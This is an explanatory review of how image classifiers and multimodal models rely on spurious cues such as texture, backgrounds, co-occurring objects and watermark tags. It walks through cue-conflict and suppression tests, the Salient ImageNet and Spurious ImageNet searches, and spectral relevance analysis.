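In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) began comparing texture with shape by testing convolutional networks and people on silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but the networks had not been trained on such images, so the cause might have been unfamiliarity rather than the missing texture.

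They therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as the cat in elephant skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories, and the researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, ResNet-50 in 22.1%, and the three other networks in 17–43%.

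The preference for texture came at least partly from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose the shape 81% of the time. The researchers also tested networks that can only combine evidence from small patches, without using their arrangement. With patches 9 pixels wide, such a network had the correct class among its five best guesses for only 10% of the repainted images, but for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, so a network can classify many ImageNet images without recognising whole shapes.

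Later researchers argued that the test favours texture. Style transfer repaints the background as well as the object, so elephant skin covers the whole cat image. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of texture restored to an initially white background.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape's class in 4% of cases and the texture's class in 21%. Restricting the choice to a preselected set of classes raised these figures to only 20% and 30%, so the published percentages leave out about half of the images. A ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that identifies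 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

Researchers still use the test. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which model the images as well as their labels, rely much more on shape than traditional convolutional networks.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one kind of cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took the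 same test, choosing from written category names because the silhouette icons in the earlier study might have nudged people towards shape.

| Share of accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
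| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that better training reduces this dependence. The two ResNet-50 rows support the point about training because both models have the same architecture. CLIP's transformer had the results closest to people's. The results also depend on the kind of image. In similar tests, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

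The comparison between texture and local shape is weaker, because the two were not suppressed equally. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves confuse a network. Comparing networks within a column is safer, because every network saw the same altered images. But the researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so the percentages may not hold for harder ones.

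The two designs also measure different things, and a single network can give both results. Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 5 to the logit for "cat", the fur adds 6, and the strongest other class has a logit of 4. Replacing the fur with elephant skin that adds 6 to "elephant" changes the network's answer to "elephant", because 6 is more than 5. Removing the fur's texture without adding another leaves the answer as "cat", because 5 is more than 4. A cue-conflict test measures which cue has more influence when two point to different classes, so it would show that this network is biased towards texture. A suppression test measures whether the remaining cues are enough, so it would show that the network can do without texture. Both tests matter for a spurious cue, since a classifier may be given an image of an object on the wrong background or with hardly any background.

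### Backgrounds and newer classifiers

Newer architectures still depend on backgrounds. In November 2026, Bersch and colleagues reported tests of 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They pasted objects onto 1,137 scenes whose original objects had been removed, and ranked each pairing by how similar the new object's class was to the original's. All 35 models, including CLIP despite its training on captions, became less accurate as the two classes grew less similar. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the least similar pairings than for the most similar.

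Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower when the object was on a plain background than in the original photographs. When the object was removed, six representative models picked the correct class out of 1,000 an average of 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The models rely mainly on the object but also use the background.

The steady decline in accuracy depends on how one defines similarity. Bersch and colleagues found it when they calculated similarity from the class weights of ten classifiers, but the curve looked different when they used distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The decline also came mostly from natural scenes. In rooms, streets and other human settings, accuracy more often rose as the mismatch between object and setting grew.

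A network can depend on a background much more heavily if the background is strongly correlated with the label in its training images. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two artificial datasets with such correlations. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. In UrbanCars, both the scene and a second object tend to match the type of car. After ordinary training, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 96.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 75.8%. On UrbanCars, the figures were 94.7% and 47.7%. Drops this large may not be typical, because the designers of these datasets built the correlations in.

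### Co-occurrence in multimodal models

Multimodal language models answer questions about images in words, so a spurious cue can affect their judgement about a scene as well as the name they give an object. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested whether two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, could tell from photographs of building sites if a worker was dangerously close to an excavator. Zhou made 355 pairs of images, with the same worker near the excavator in one and well away from it in the other, and a third version of each scene with no worker.

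Qwen answered "hazard" for 11% of the scenes without a worker, 76% of those with a distant worker and 85% of those with a nearby one. The worker's presence therefore changed its answers far more than the worker's position did. Even in the quarter of scenes with the most distant workers, Qwen raised a false alarm about two-thirds of the time. Similarly, on unedited photographs that all contained both a worker and an excavator, it flagged 65 of 70 dangerous scenes but cleared only 8 of 70 safe ones.

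InternVL answered "hazard" for every image, including those without a worker. Adding a distant worker raised its hazard score about three times as much as moving the worker into the danger zone, but the score was already high enough for that answer without a worker. An excavator and a question about danger were sufficient, so co-occurrence explains InternVL's answers less well than Qwen's.

These models are small, and a bias toward false alarms might be reasonable because the prompt concerned safety. But that bias doesn't explain why Qwen judged most scenes safe once the worker was gone. The tendency also appears outside building sites. Zhou cites a 2025 benchmark by Xu and colleagues on which all the mainstream multimodal models were susceptible to misleading co-occurrences between objects.

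Both models' internal activations contained information about the worker's position. Zhou trained a simple linear classifier on each model's activations to tell whether the worker was near or far. Given a random pair of one near and one far image, the classifier ranked the near one as nearer 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL. The models' own hazard scores ranked such pairs correctly only 68% and 63% of the time. However, the Qwen classifier did no better than chance on unedited photographs, so it may have learned something specific to the edited scenes.

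### From behaviour to features

A background gap of 14 points doesn't show which of ResNet-50's 2,048 penultimate features cause it. One network could have this gap because it uses water to recognise fish, and another because it uses branches to recognise birds. Correcting the dependence, or predicting which photographs will trigger it, requires knowing which features are responsible.

Moayeri and colleagues looked for the cues by making Grad-CAM maps and selecting photographs in which the map fell mostly outside the object. In these photographs, the maps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and branches and bird feeders for birds. But the maps overlapped with the objects to about the same extent in all the models, even though the models had differed greatly in the noise test. The maps therefore suggested possible cues but did not measure how much each model depended on them. They also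 covered whole classes rather than single features.

A cue's effect may spread beyond its location in the image. Wang and Lu ran each network on an image with a cue and on a matching image without it. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue. In early layers, the replacement undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In most images, it stopped working about 60% of the way through the network, because by then the cue had affected activations elsewhere. A late feature influenced by the background could therefore be active on the object.

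The dependence may also be spread over many features. Zhou found single sparse autoencoder latents in Qwen that detected workers and excavators fairly well, but the best latent for whether the worker was near or far did little better than chance. The false alarms persisted when Zhou removed groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and when Zhou ablated individual neurons.

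## How were spurious features found across ImageNet?

Two research groups have searched all of ImageNet for spurious features. Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers to judge individual neurons, at first for 232 classes and later, with Mazda Moayeri, for all 1,000. Neuhaus and colleagues judged combinations of neurons and then collected photographs that show a spurious feature without the object. Both groups studied adversarially robust versions of ResNet-50 and then tested whether ordinary networks rely on the same features. Their lists differ considerably, and the bird feeder, for example, is on only one.

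### Choosing which neurons to inspect

With 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes, there are about two million pairs of a neuron and a class. Singla and Feizi inspected only the five neurons that matter most to each class. They define the importance of neuron j for class k as its average contribution to the logit:

Iₖⱼ = wₖⱼ φ̄ⱼ

Here φ̄ⱼ is the neuron's mean value over the training images that the network assigns to class k. Averaging the formula for the logit over the same images gives

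average of fₖ = Σⱼ Iₖⱼ + bₖ

so the importances of all the neurons, plus a constant, add up to the average logit.

An earlier method by Singla, Nushi and colleagues picked the neurons whose values best predicted the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that this can miss the most successful spurious features. If a cue appears in nearly every photograph of a class, the network may use the cue to classify them all correctly, which leaves no mistakes to predict.

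To save money, the researchers began with 232 classes. They selected the 50 classes with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest, using both an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 and two ways of grouping the images, then merged the lists. The sample therefore contains unusually easy and hard classes.

Five workers judged each pair of a neuron and a class. They saw the neuron's five top-activating images, with heatmaps and feature attacks, beside a description of the class and three example photographs. They then decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi counted the neuron as spurious for that class. This happened for 160 of the 1,160 pairs, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious neuron.

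Each of the five ranks had at least 19 spurious neurons, and they were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the first three. Inspecting only five neurons therefore probably misses some, and Singla and Feizi suggest looking at more. They also note that the method may not work for cues without a location in the image, such as a person's gender, because a heatmap can't highlight them.

The workers judged only five images per neuron. But the second study described earlier confirmed 152 of the 160 labels, so Singla and Feizi extended each label to the 65 images in the class that activate the neuron most. They used these images' activation maps as rough outlines of the cue, so nobody had to draw outlines by hand. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images with maps of core and spurious regions.

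### Adding noise to a region

A worker's label describes what a neuron in the robust network responds to. It doesn't show whether an ordinary network uses the same cue. To test this, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the cue and measured how much accuracy an ordinary ResNet-50 lost:

x′ = x + σ (z ⊙ m)

Here z is a random number for each pixel, m is the activation map, with values from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The constant σ sets the overall strength of the noise and was 0.25 in the main test. At that setting, a pixel where the map is 0.4 gets noise of strength 0.1, a pixel where it is 0 is unchanged, and a person can still see what is in the picture. Singla and Feizi chose noise because painting the region black would create images unlike any in the training set, and a network might fail on them for that reason alone.

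The earlier drake result comes from this test. The ordinary network classified 95.4% of the drake training images correctly. Noise on the regions of the two spurious features, which include the water, lowered accuracy by 41.5 and 46.2 percentage points, or 27 and 30 of the 65 photographs. Noise on the three core features, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points, or three photographs. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

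However, the spurious regions of the drake images also received more noise in total, because their maps were larger or brighter. Singla and Feizi measured the overall size of the change to each image, which averaged 47 and 55 for the two spurious features and 29 to 37 for the core ones. When they increased σ for the core features until the changes were about as large, accuracy fell by 8 to 17 points. The network still depended more on the surroundings than on the bird, but the gap was smaller.

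They made the same adjustment where necessary for 15 of the 34 classes. With similar amounts of noise, the spurious region still mattered more in 11 of them. The two regions were about even for "bulbul", and the core region mattered more for "house finch", "coucal" and "jacamar". For "house finch", the loss from noise on the core region rose from 3 to 60 points, compared with 25 points for the spurious region. "Band aid" needed no adjustment because the amounts of noise on the two regions were already nearly equal. The loss was 43 points from noise on the spurious region and 6 from noise on the core region.

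Across all classes, noise on core and spurious regions lowered accuracy by similar amounts in four ordinary networks. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. But the soft maps used to place the noise may be too coarse to support this, because their edges spill over onto neighbouring parts of the image. If the map for water has a value of 0.6 on a duck's breast, the breast gets more than half of the full noise, and some of the lost accuracy may come from noise on the bird. The test photographs are also the 5% of each class in which the feature is most active, so a typical drake photograph may depend less on the water.

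### Extending the search to 1,000 classes

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) asked workers the same questions about the other 768 classes. The workers judged the neuron to be spurious in another 468 class-neuron pairs, bringing the total to 630 out of 5,000, in 357 classes. The rate was 12% among the new pairs and 14% among the original ones, so the unusual choice of the first 232 classes had made little difference.

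They also tested whether each label held for 260 images, the top fifth of a class. Workers compared heatmaps from 15 of these images, in three groups of five, and a label passed only if the heatmaps agreed within and between the groups. Labels passed for 96.5% of core features and 86.8% of spurious ones. Spurious features probably did worse because almost every photograph in a class shows the object, whereas a spurious cue may be missing from most of them. For example, if a feeder appears in 15% of the hummingbird photographs, the top 20% must include some without a feeder.

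Singla and colleagues criticise the original noise test because it used different photographs for core and spurious features, the maps of spurious features are less reliable, and the two kinds of map often overlap. Their new test uses one set of photographs. It merges the maps of the core features in each image, expands the result by 30 pixels, and treats everything outside as spurious. This mostly keeps the noise off the object, but the outside region now includes scenery that no feature responds to, and a cue that touches the object may count as core. The new test therefore measures dependence on surroundings in general and can't show which cue is responsible.

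They summarise the results as relative core sensitivity, which is calculated like the relative foreground sensitivity described above, but with core regions in place of the foreground. Among 42 models, it averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, which suggests that transformers depend more on the surroundings. CLIP transformers that classify by comparing the image with the class names had the lowest value. Overall accuracy did not predict relative core sensitivity well. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, two convolutional networks, differed in accuracy by less than half a point on clean images but by 9 points when the noise was outside the core regions.

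### Splitting a logit into components

Feature importance is an average, so it tends to be higher for neurons that are active in most photographs of a class. Suppose a neuron for bills adds 3 to the logit of "hummingbird" in every photograph, while a neuron for feeders adds 10 in the 15% of photographs with a feeder and nothing in the others. The bill neuron has an importance of 3 and the feeder neuron has an importance of only 1.5. However, the feeder neuron's contribution has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 × 10² = 12.75, compared with zero for the bill neuron.

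Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look for whatever varies within a class. They use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. For each image x, they first list how much each of the D = 2,048 neurons contributes to the class:

ψₖ(x) = (wₖ₁ φ₁(x), …, wₖD φD(x))

The entries of this list add up to the logit, apart from the constant bₖ. They then subtract the average list for the class's training images, ψ̄ₖ, and apply PCA to the differences. The result is D directions v₁, v₂, … that all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Every image's difference from the average is a sum of steps along these directions:

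ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ = Σₗ vₗ ⟨ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ, vₗ⟩

The angle brackets mean that one multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. To get from this equation to the logit, add up the entries on both sides. If sₗ is the sum of the entries of vₗ, then

αₗ(x) = sₗ ⟨ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ, vₗ⟩

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + (sum of the entries of ψ̄ₖ) + bₖ

The last two terms are the same for every image, so αₗ(x) is exactly how much component l raises or lowers the logit compared with its average over the class.

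For example, suppose two neurons have average contributions of (2, 3) and PCA finds the directions v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The entries of v₁ add up to 1.4, and those of v₂ add up to 0.2.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the two neurons | (5, 7) | (3, 1) |
| Difference from the average | (3, 4) | (1, −2) |
| Step along v₁ | 5 | −1 |
| Step along v₂ | 0 | 2 |
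| α₁ (step × 1.4) | 7 | −1.4 |
| α₂ (step × 0.2) | 0 | 0.4 |
| α₁ + α₂ + average total of 5 | 12 | 4 |

The last row matches the sum of the two neurons' contributions, 5 + 7 and 3 + 1. Photograph B differs from the average mostly along v₂, but this difference hardly affects its logit because the entries of v₂ nearly cancel. Its negative α₁ means it has less than usual of whatever the first component responds to.

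A component combines many neurons, so it can pick out a cue that no single neuron responds to. The components are also perpendicular, so each one describes variation that the others leave out, whereas two neurons can respond to the same thing. But a cue that is equally strong in every training photograph of a class doesn't vary, so it would be part of the constant term and no component would reveal it. Feature importance might reveal it, so the two methods are likely to miss different cues.

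### Finding components with a cue but no object

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance and visualised each one by altering a plain grey image to raise αₗ. They kept the ten visualisations with the highest predicted probability for the class.

The procedure raises only one component and does not aim for a high class probability. So if a visualisation shows a feeder without a bird and the network still confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful spurious cue. If the network is not confident, it may have learned the cue, but the cue alone is not enough to make it predict the class.

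A machine learning researcher then examined the ten components for every class. For each component, the researcher saw the visualisation and the five training images with the highest αₗ, all with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the visualisation mainly showed something that did not belong to the class, the five images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object. Each class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person rejected 15 of them, which left Neuhaus and colleagues with 322 spurious components in 230 classes.

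### Testing real photographs of the cue alone

Visualisations are artificial images, so the group looked for real photographs that showed the same effect. They ranked the nine million photographs in the public OpenImages collection by αₗ and examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a photograph if it contained no object of the class and three ordinary networks also assigned it to that class. In the examples they describe, the number of photographs kept ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car". The freight car photographs showed graffiti. Many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers because OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders. The group found more pictures of feeders by searching the photo site Flickr.

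These photographs meet the definition of a harmful cue without any masking or added noise. They do not show how often the cue causes a mistake, because the group kept only photographs that the networks got wrong. To check this, the group collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings by canals and US flags, without using any network to choose them. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". Thirty photographs are too few for a precise rate, but the mistakes were clearly common.

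In a later test, *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) used an image generator to alter photographs of a fireboat and an alligator so that they raised a component for "great white shark". The generator changed the surface of the water but added no part of a shark. The network then predicted "great white shark", although the fireboat and the alligator were still visible.

Augustin and colleagues also tested two of the neurons that workers had judged spurious in Singla and Feizi's study. Raising the activation of a neuron for "fiddler crab" added sand to a photograph, and lowering it removed the sand. A neuron for "prairie chicken" did the same with dry grass. The network's confidence in the class changed greatly, even though the animals hardly changed. Augustin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the cues are harmful. The experiment shows that the network relies on them,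 but because the animals were still in the pictures, it did not test whether sand or grass alone would trigger the class.

### The Spurious ImageNet benchmark

To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of their spurious features, each from a different class, and collected 75 photographs of each feature. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the feature without the class's object, and at least two of four networks assigned it to that class. The four networks were the robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary convolutional networks. The resulting dataset of 7,500 photographs is called Spurious ImageNet.

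A network's score measures how well it separates these photographs from ImageNet's 50 test images of the same class. For each image, the researchers take the probability that the network gives the class. They then calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of pairs in which the test image gets a higher probability than the photograph of the cue. With 50 test images and 75 photographs, there are 3,750 pairs per class. An AUC of 1 means that every real example of the class scores above every photograph of the cue, and 0.5 means that the network can't tell the two groups apart. The final score is the mean over the 100 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues reported these results in 2023:

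| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| BEiT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |
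| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and LAION-2B is a collection of about two billion captioned images. ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B each appear twice in the table, and both scored higher when they were trained on ImageNet-21k first. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network that confuses a feeder with a hummingbird makes errors during training and has to learn the difference. Versions of the two networks trained only on ImageNet-21k scored higher still, at 0.943 and 0.931, so further training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes undid part of the gain. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features come mainly from the training set, not from the design of the network.

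A network can have a high AUC and still mislabel many photographs, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a network gives every real quill a probability of 0.99 and every page of handwriting 0.8, its AUC is 1, but it still labels every page "quill". The ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", but it gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting. For "puck", its AUC was 0.69, and it gave the label to every photograph without a puck.

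The group used four networks to help select the photographs, which also affects the comparison because a network similar to one of the four will tend to make the same mistakes. One of the four was ConvNeXt-B, a smaller version of ConvNeXt-L. This may partly explain why ConvNeXt-L scored below ViT-B, even though ViT-B is less accurate.

Among networks trained only on ImageNet, the transformers ViT-B and VOLO-D5 did better on Spurious ImageNet than the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. The benchmark therefore does not confirm the finding that transformers depend more on surroundings than convolutional networks do. However, the two tests measure different things. The noise test damages the surroundings and leaves the object in view, while Spurious ImageNet shows the intact cue without the object. A network could need undisturbed surroundings to recognise a duck and still not classify an empty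 pond as a duck.

### Why the two lists differ

The neuron search found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, and the component search found 322 in 230 classes. The lists differ partly because the searches used different criteria. Singla and Feizi counted any cue that is not part of the object, as long as at least three of five workers agreed. Neuhaus and colleagues counted only harmful cues and required both of their judges to agree. At least 127 of the 357 classes in the neuron search have no spurious feature in the component search. Some of these classes probably have cues that the network uses but that can't trigger the class on their own.

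The component search also found features that the neuron search had missed, which stricter criteria can't explain. For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, the neuron search had reported no spurious feature. These classes include "hummingbird" (where the cue is feeders), "koala" (eucalyptus leaves) and "freight car" (graffiti). Singla and Feizi's instructions to the workers included graffiti as an example, so the workers would presumably have recognised the cue if a neuron had clearly shown it. The problem was therefore probably the choice of neurons.

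The two groups had used different robust networks, which could also have caused the difference. To rule this out, Neuhaus and colleagues applied PCA to Singla and Feizi's network and compared its top five components with its top five neurons. For "hummingbird", the five neurons had similar top-activating images and none revealed the feeder, but one of the components did. The network also scored poorly on the photographs for all three classes, so it had learned the cues even though the five neurons did not reveal them.

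Duplicates were common among the neurons. For "badger", three of the five had exactly the same five top-activating images, so the workers judged the same images three times. For "groom", four neurons had very similar images, but the workers called three of them spurious and one core, in votes as close as three to two. Components also overlapped, but much less often than neurons. The worst case was "lumbermill", where two pairs of components showed mostly the same tree trunks and planks.

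These comparisons come from the group that developed the component method, and they mostly concern what the neuron analysis missed. The workers' labels for the neurons they saw have some independent support. *Diffexplainer* (2024) generated images for the features in 90 classes of Salient ImageNet and reports considerable agreement with the workers on which features were core and which were spurious.

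### Does the list fit ordinary networks?

Both searches used the internal features of robust networks, which seem to rely on backgrounds more than ordinary networks do. The lists could therefore contain cues that ordinary networks ignore, and they could lack cues that only ordinary networks use.

Singla and Feizi's noise test shows that a neuron's importance rank in the robust network poorly predicts how much an ordinary network depends on the cue that neuron detects. The most important neuron for "bullet train" was spurious, but adding noise to its region lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.5 points, or one photograph in 65. For "sandbar", adding noise to the region of the fifth most important neuron lowered accuracy by 60 points.

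The best evidence about harmful cues comes from MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, 2024). They ran four networks on the Spurious ImageNet photographs for six classes and counted how often each network predicted the class even though its object was missing. One was the robust ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues had used for their search. The other three were two ordinary ResNet-50s with different training and a ViT-B, which were not used to select the photographs.

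| Class (cue) | Robust ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, older training | ResNet-50, newer training | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (red flowers, feeders) | 93% | 60% | 37% | 33% |
| Freight car (graffiti) | 99% | 73% | 89% | 83% |
| Fireboat (water jet) | 64% | 67% | 68% | 45% |
| Gondola (houses, river) | 99% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Flagpole (US flag) | 100% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Koala (plants, trees) | 48% | 48% | 51% | 39% |
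| Mean of the six | 84% | 65% | 69% | 58% |

The cues transfer to ordinary networks, each of which predicted the missing object in more than half of the photographs on average, but how well they transfer depends on the class. Flags misled all four networks almost every time, whereas the flowers and feeders misled the robust network about two to three times as often as they misled the ViT-B and the newer ResNet-50. A robust network's result for one class is therefore not a reliable estimate of an ordinary network's result for that class. The percentages are higher than they would be for randomly chosen photographs of flags or feeders, because every photograph had already misled at least two networks.

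MaungMaung and colleagues then picked six photographs per class that had misled all four networks and used them to adapt an image generator. ViT-B labelled 98% of the generated hummingbird images "hummingbird", compared with 33% of the real photographs. So some form of the cue also misleads the transformer, although most feeders or flowers may not look like it. In another test, they recoloured a red flower that a network had labelled "hummingbird", and the label changed. The network did not label a backpack in the style of the same flower "hummingbird" either. This was only one example, but it suggests that "red" and "flower" are each too broad to describe the cue.

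Two later studies searched for spurious cues in different ways. *Corner Cases* (2025) removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps and tested which classes networks could still identify. Accuracy stayed high for classes such as "gondola", "potter's wheel", "snorkel" and "geyser", and was low for many dog breeds. Gondolas are also on both earlier lists, so three quite different methods indicate that networks recognise them partly by their surroundings. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) found images in which a network predicted an absent class instead of a clearly visible one because of another item in the picture. The cues came from one network but also strongly affected others, including the large transformer ViT-L/16.

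The number of cues the robust networks missed is harder to estimate, because all the transfer tests start from cues that a search has already found. The missed cues probably include textures. Augustin and colleagues generated images that a robust transformer classified confidently and an ordinary one did not recognise. The objects kept their shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, so the robust network needed much less texture than the ordinary one. If an ordinary network depends on a fine background texture that a robust network barely responds to, neither search is likely to find it.

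## How are watermarks and other unsuspected cues found?

In the ImageNet searches described so far, a person judged a few features or components for each class. Such a search can easily miss a cue that appears in few photographs or that people tend to overlook, such as a line of small print in a corner. Other methods compute an attribution map for every image in a class and look for maps that resemble each other. If a classifier relies on the same corner in a hundred photographs, their maps form a group, and a person can find the cue by looking at only a few of them, without having to guess it first.

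Researchers call a model that gives right answers for the wrong reason a Clever Hans predictor. The name comes from a Berlin horse that became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic but was actually reading its questioner's body language.

### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known case in image classification also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the patterns of edges in an image and takes a weighted sum of the summaries. They recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for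 the Fisher vector classifier.

The network's attribution maps covered the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps often centred on the lower left corner, where a website had printed its copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets had this tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased it from a photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, and adding it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the classifier detect a horse. Erasing the tag hardly affected the network.

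Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the classifiers depended on it. The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for different areas of the image, so it can easily learn to use one corner. The network already had features for horse-like animals, because ImageNet has classes for zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses).

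### Spectral relevance analysis

The team first found the tag by looking at maps one by one, which would take too long for a large dataset. They then developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps automatically.

The first step is to compute the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the classifier's output and distributes it backwards through the layers. If zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i contributed to neuron j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the share of the output already assigned to neuron j, then neuron i receives

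Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) Rⱼ

where m runs over all the neurons that feed into j. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 9, and two neurons below it contributed 4 and 2. They receive 6 and 3. Nothing is lost on the way, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the output. The map has as many values as the image has pixels, so it can show a cue much smaller than one cell of a 7 by 7 grid.

Next, the method reduces each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. This makes maps of different shapes comparable and saves computation. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells gave similar results.

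The third step links each map to the few others that are most similar to it. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if either of maps i and j is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 if not. W is the table of these values, and D is a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal. Their difference is called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

The eigenvalues of L, which are numbers calculated from the table, show how many groups the maps form. L has one zero eigenvalue for each group that has no links to the others. Suppose three maps highlight a tag, three highlight a horse, and each map is linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called the eigengap, still points to two groups.

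Finally, a standard clustering algorithm assigns each map to a group, and a person looks at the photographs in the unusual groups. The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The remaining two showed the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

The tag probably formed two groups because the analysis compares maps cell by cell, and the tag falls in different cells depending on the photograph's shape. A cue whose position varies between photographs may therefore not form a group.

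When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the photographs themselves, they got one large group, arranged by colour and composition, which did not reveal the tag. A tag covers very few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it can account for most of the relevance in a map. The convolutional network's maps also formed one large group, as one would expect if the network ignored the tag.

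### Cues that preprocessing adds

The team already knew about the tag, so finding it again was mainly a check on the method. The analysis also revealed a cue they had missed when they inspected the maps of all 20 classes by hand. The convolutional network needed square images, so the engineers had filled the space beside each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the space another way strongly affected the network's output.

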